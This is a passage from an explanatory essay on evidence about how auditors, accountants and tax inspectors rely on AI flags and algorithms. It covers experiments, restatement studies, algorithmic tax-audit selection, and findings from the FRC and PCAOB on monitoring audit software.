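An earlier version of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes an experiment with 170 auditors who had an average of four years' experience at the Big Four, the largest accounting firms. They audited an invented bank that might have overstated its profit by $28 million because it assumed that the property securing its loans had risen sharply in value. Some auditors received evidence of this from their firm's human specialists, and others received the same evidence from its AI system. The researchers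 also varied whether the bank had reached its figures by applying market data uniformly or by relying on the judgement of its loan staff. The auditors then proposed a correction.

| How the bank estimated property values | Average correction, evidence from human specialists | Average correction, evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform use of market data | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |
| Judgement of loan staff | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |

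When the bank's method looked systematic, auditors who heard from the AI proposed a correction 43% smaller than those who heard from people. When the bank relied on its staff's judgement, the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Auditors may have trusted the systematic method too much, since managers had as much room to bias its result as they did when the bank relied on staff judgement.

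The finding that the discount depends on the bank's method is fragile, though. The researchers left out 29 people who misremembered the source of the evidence or the bank's method, and with everyone included, the difference between the two rows is no longer statistically significant (one-tailed p = 0.16). The task also had no correct answer, so a smaller correction isn't necessarily a mistake. Only 4% of participants had used AI on an audit, which would be unusual now.

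Later studies have found that people sometimes prefer AI. The Wisconsin School of Business describes an experiment in which 115 financial executives valued a patent for a fictional company, then saw an auditor's figure. Executives whose own companies used AI moved nearly 20% closer to that figure when it came from AI. Auditors challenge estimates made by executives like these, so a flag from AI may be easier to defend to a client than auditors expect.

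Auditors can also trust software too much when it supports a convenient answer. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* reports an experiment in which a tool's apparent sophistication could bias auditors when its results supported the client's preferred conclusion. The bias didn't appear when a supervisor had expressed concern that auditors were overlooking evidence of misstatements. Together with the results from Commerford and colleagues, this suggests that auditors doubt software when it flags a problem in the accounts but trust it when it doesn't.

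Reliance also depends on the type of software and the decision. Ulla and Commerford found in *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates* that auditors were more willing to rely on an algorithm that keeps learning when the quantity they had to estimate was very uncertain. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla found in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that a high but imperfect accuracy rate increases people's reliance on an algorithm less than on a human adviser, and that this gap is wider for decisions about financial reporting than about running the business. Publishing a critic's precision may therefore increase auditors' reliance on it less than their firm hopes.

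Some of the resistance may be defensive. According to Gies College of Business (2026), auditors who feel that AI threatens the value of their skills protect themselves by discounting good advice that relies on it. Writing for the Illinois CPA Society (2026), the researchers say that auditors discounted a specialist's AI-based advice after thinking about their weakest professional skills, but not after thinking about their strongest. In a second experiment, auditors who had thought about their strengths gave the advice more weight than a neutral group did, which was an improvement because the advice was sound. The same exercise might also make auditors more willing to accept bad advice.

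### Restatements at firms that invest in AI

These experiments isolate one decision. The broadest evidence from real audits is in Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues (2022), *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?* They used more than 310,000 employee profiles to estimate how many AI specialists worked at the 36 largest US accounting firms between 2010 and 2019, then looked at how often the firms' clients issued restatements, which are corrections to published accounts.

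An increase of one standard deviation in a firm's share of AI workers over three years (a fairly typical difference between firms) went with a 5.0% lower likelihood of a restatement, a 1.4% lower likelihood of a material restatement, and a 0.3% lower likelihood of a restatement-related investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Firms didn't choose their AI investment at random, so those that hired AI workers may have improved their audits in other ways at the same time. Fedyk and colleagues did find that neither hiring people with general software and data skills nor the clients' own use of AI explained the result.

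The study can't isolate the effect of anomaly flags. Audit partners told the researchers that they used AI to detect anomalies and fraud, but also to assess risk and to match orders with invoices. So the fall in restatements could come from the flags, from better decisions about where to look, or from auditors having more time to look.

Like reversal rates for benefits decisions, the number of restatements also depends on both how many errors there are and who looks for them. Suppose auditors miss 100 misstatements and companies later discover 20% of them, which leads to 20 restatements. Restatements would fall to 18 if better audits cut the missed misstatements to 90, but also if auditors still missed 100 and the discovery rate fell to 18%. The discovery rate could fall if the same software checks the accounts every year, because it may miss the same error again. Better software could also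 increase restatements for a while by exposing mistakes from earlier years.

Firms also had 5.7% fewer junior employees three years after the same increase in AI workers, and 11.8% fewer after four years. Junior auditors do much of the detailed checking, so firms may be losing people who would have noticed problems the software didn't flag. Problems that nobody finds don't show up in the restatement rate.

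### AI that prepares accounts or chooses cases

Accountants also use AI for the bookkeeping itself. In *Human + AI in Accounting*, Choi and Xie (2025) surveyed 277 accountants and studied data from 79 small and medium-sized companies whose accounting software used generative AI. Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients per week and closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner, according to CFO Dive. The accounting firms had chosen to use AI, so they may have been more efficient anyway. Choi and Xie registered an experiment with about 300 accountants partly to deal with this problem.

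This AI prepares work for an accountant to check, so it isn't a critic. But it also shows how confident it is, and a low confidence score works much like a flag on its own output. Stanford GSB reports that senior accountants stepped in when the AI's confidence dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept its output even when it was marked as uncertain, and gained less from using it. The juniors may have accepted uncertain output more often because they didn't know how to check it, or because they had less time or different clients.

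Tax authorities use algorithms at an earlier stage, to choose whom to audit. In Senegal, tax inspectors selected half of one year's audits and an algorithm selected the other half. The algorithm scored companies using inconsistencies and anomalies in their tax declarations and other data (Bachas, Brockmeyer and Ferreira, 2021). Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues report in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* that inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits the algorithm had chosen, and that these audits detected 47% less evasion.

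In another version of the paper, Bachas and colleagues put the shortfall in detected evasion at 89% and add that the algorithm didn't reduce corruption. In the 2021 draft, rates of evasion were similar under both methods, but the inspectors' cases led to larger total fines because the inspectors picked bigger companies. The size of the difference is uncertain, though the inspectors did better in all three versions. They may have known things about local companies that weren't in the data. They may also have worked harder on cases they had chosen, just as auditors were keener to follow up tests they had developed. The experiment's comparison of the two selection methods includes any such difference in effort.

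Results from Italy are more favourable to algorithms. In *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues used past tax returns and audits of sole proprietors to estimate that replacing the least productive audits with ones chosen by machine learning could raise substantially more revenue. Past audits cover only taxpayers whom somebody chose to audit, and the researchers developed a method to deal with this. But their estimate can't show whether inspectors would willingly carry out the new audits. Neither study tests error flags, since the algorithm selects files but doesn't help inspectors find evasion in them.

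### What regulators have found

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (June 2025) examined how the UK's six largest audit firms approve and monitor automated tools, including some that use machine learning to analyse every journal entry. None of the firms formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. They mostly tracked how many audit teams used the more popular tools, typically for licensing purposes. SSA similarly counted uses of Insight but not remands. Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations in its approval paperwork, although others said they covered them in training.

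The firms supplied this information in 2024 and said they were looking to improve their monitoring, so some may now monitor better. The FRC has since issued guidance on generative AI and AI agents, with examples such as reviewing contracts. ICAS's *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies* notes that the guidance concerns how firms can gain confidence in a tool's output and isn't a response to known audit failures. Firms need that confidence, but a firm with a very accurate tool could still not know whether its auditors act on the flags.

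In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of listed companies. It reports a Part I.A deficiency, its most serious type of finding, when it believes a firm didn't obtain enough appropriate evidence for its opinion. Inspectors found such deficiencies in 18 of the 64 audits by EY, one of the Big Four, that they reviewed in 2024 (28%). The rate fell to 5% in 2025. EY called the drop a direct result of spending $1 billion on technology and talent, including more use of AI, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*.

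A fall that large is unlikely to be chance, but the results don't show that AI caused it. EY's spending covered staff as well as software, and there was no comparison group. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* reports improvements across the Big Four, which could have a shared cause, such as less demanding inspections. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) cites cuts at the PCAOB and raises the suspicion that its inspectors are under pressure to overlook problems at the largest firms. This is only a suspicion, but the deficiency rates alone can't rule it out.

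The evidence from smaller audits is less favourable. The PCAOB's 2026 report on auditors of brokers and dealers covers 103 audits, and journal entries were among the areas with the most deficiencies, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026). Anomaly software is meant to help with this work, but the bulletin's summary doesn't link the deficiencies to any software, so they could reflect bad tools, unused tools or a lack of tools.

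Inspections measure whether auditors did enough work, not whether the accounts were right. An auditor may skip a test and still be correct that the accounts are sound, or do every required test and miss a clever fraud. The PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* also state that inspections aren't designed to find every deficiency in the audits they cover. Reviewers may also be biased against software. Another article in the Journal of Accountancy describes two experiments in which experienced reviewers rated audits that used data analytics as lower in quality than traditional ones, although both gave the same level of assurance. This is probably because people tend to judge quality by effort.

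Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025) reports that PCAOB board member Christina Ho said in November 2025 that the regulator had fallen behind on AI and that firms needed guidance on checking their models. The next month, the PCAOB's acting chair warned that relying too much on AI threatens auditors' scepticism, according to Accounting Today's *The AI revolution in accounting is real. So is the new risk*. The experiments make this warning plausible, but inspection results don't yet show how often overreliance on AI weakens auditors' scepticism.

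### Looking for errors that nobody flagged

Re-examining a random sample of finished work hardly helps with ledgers, because serious errors are rare. In the invented example, the stricter software leaves 10 errors among almost a million unflagged entries. A random sample of 600 of those entries has about a 0.6% chance of including any of them. If the sample contains no errors, auditors can conclude only that the error rate is probably below 0.5%, so there could still be nearly 5,000 errors.

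Fraudsters also try to keep their entries out of the flagged group, as the managers who stayed below $5,000 did. Someone who knows how a company's software scores entries could do the same. With estimates, it may be unclear even in hindsight whether the auditors missed anything, because a bank's loans going bad doesn't prove that its estimate was unreasonable at the time.

Planting errors, as Lyell and colleagues did with prescriptions, is more practical. An audit firm could add invented misstatements to copies of old ledgers, including some that the software misses, and have some auditors review the copies with the software's flags and others without them.
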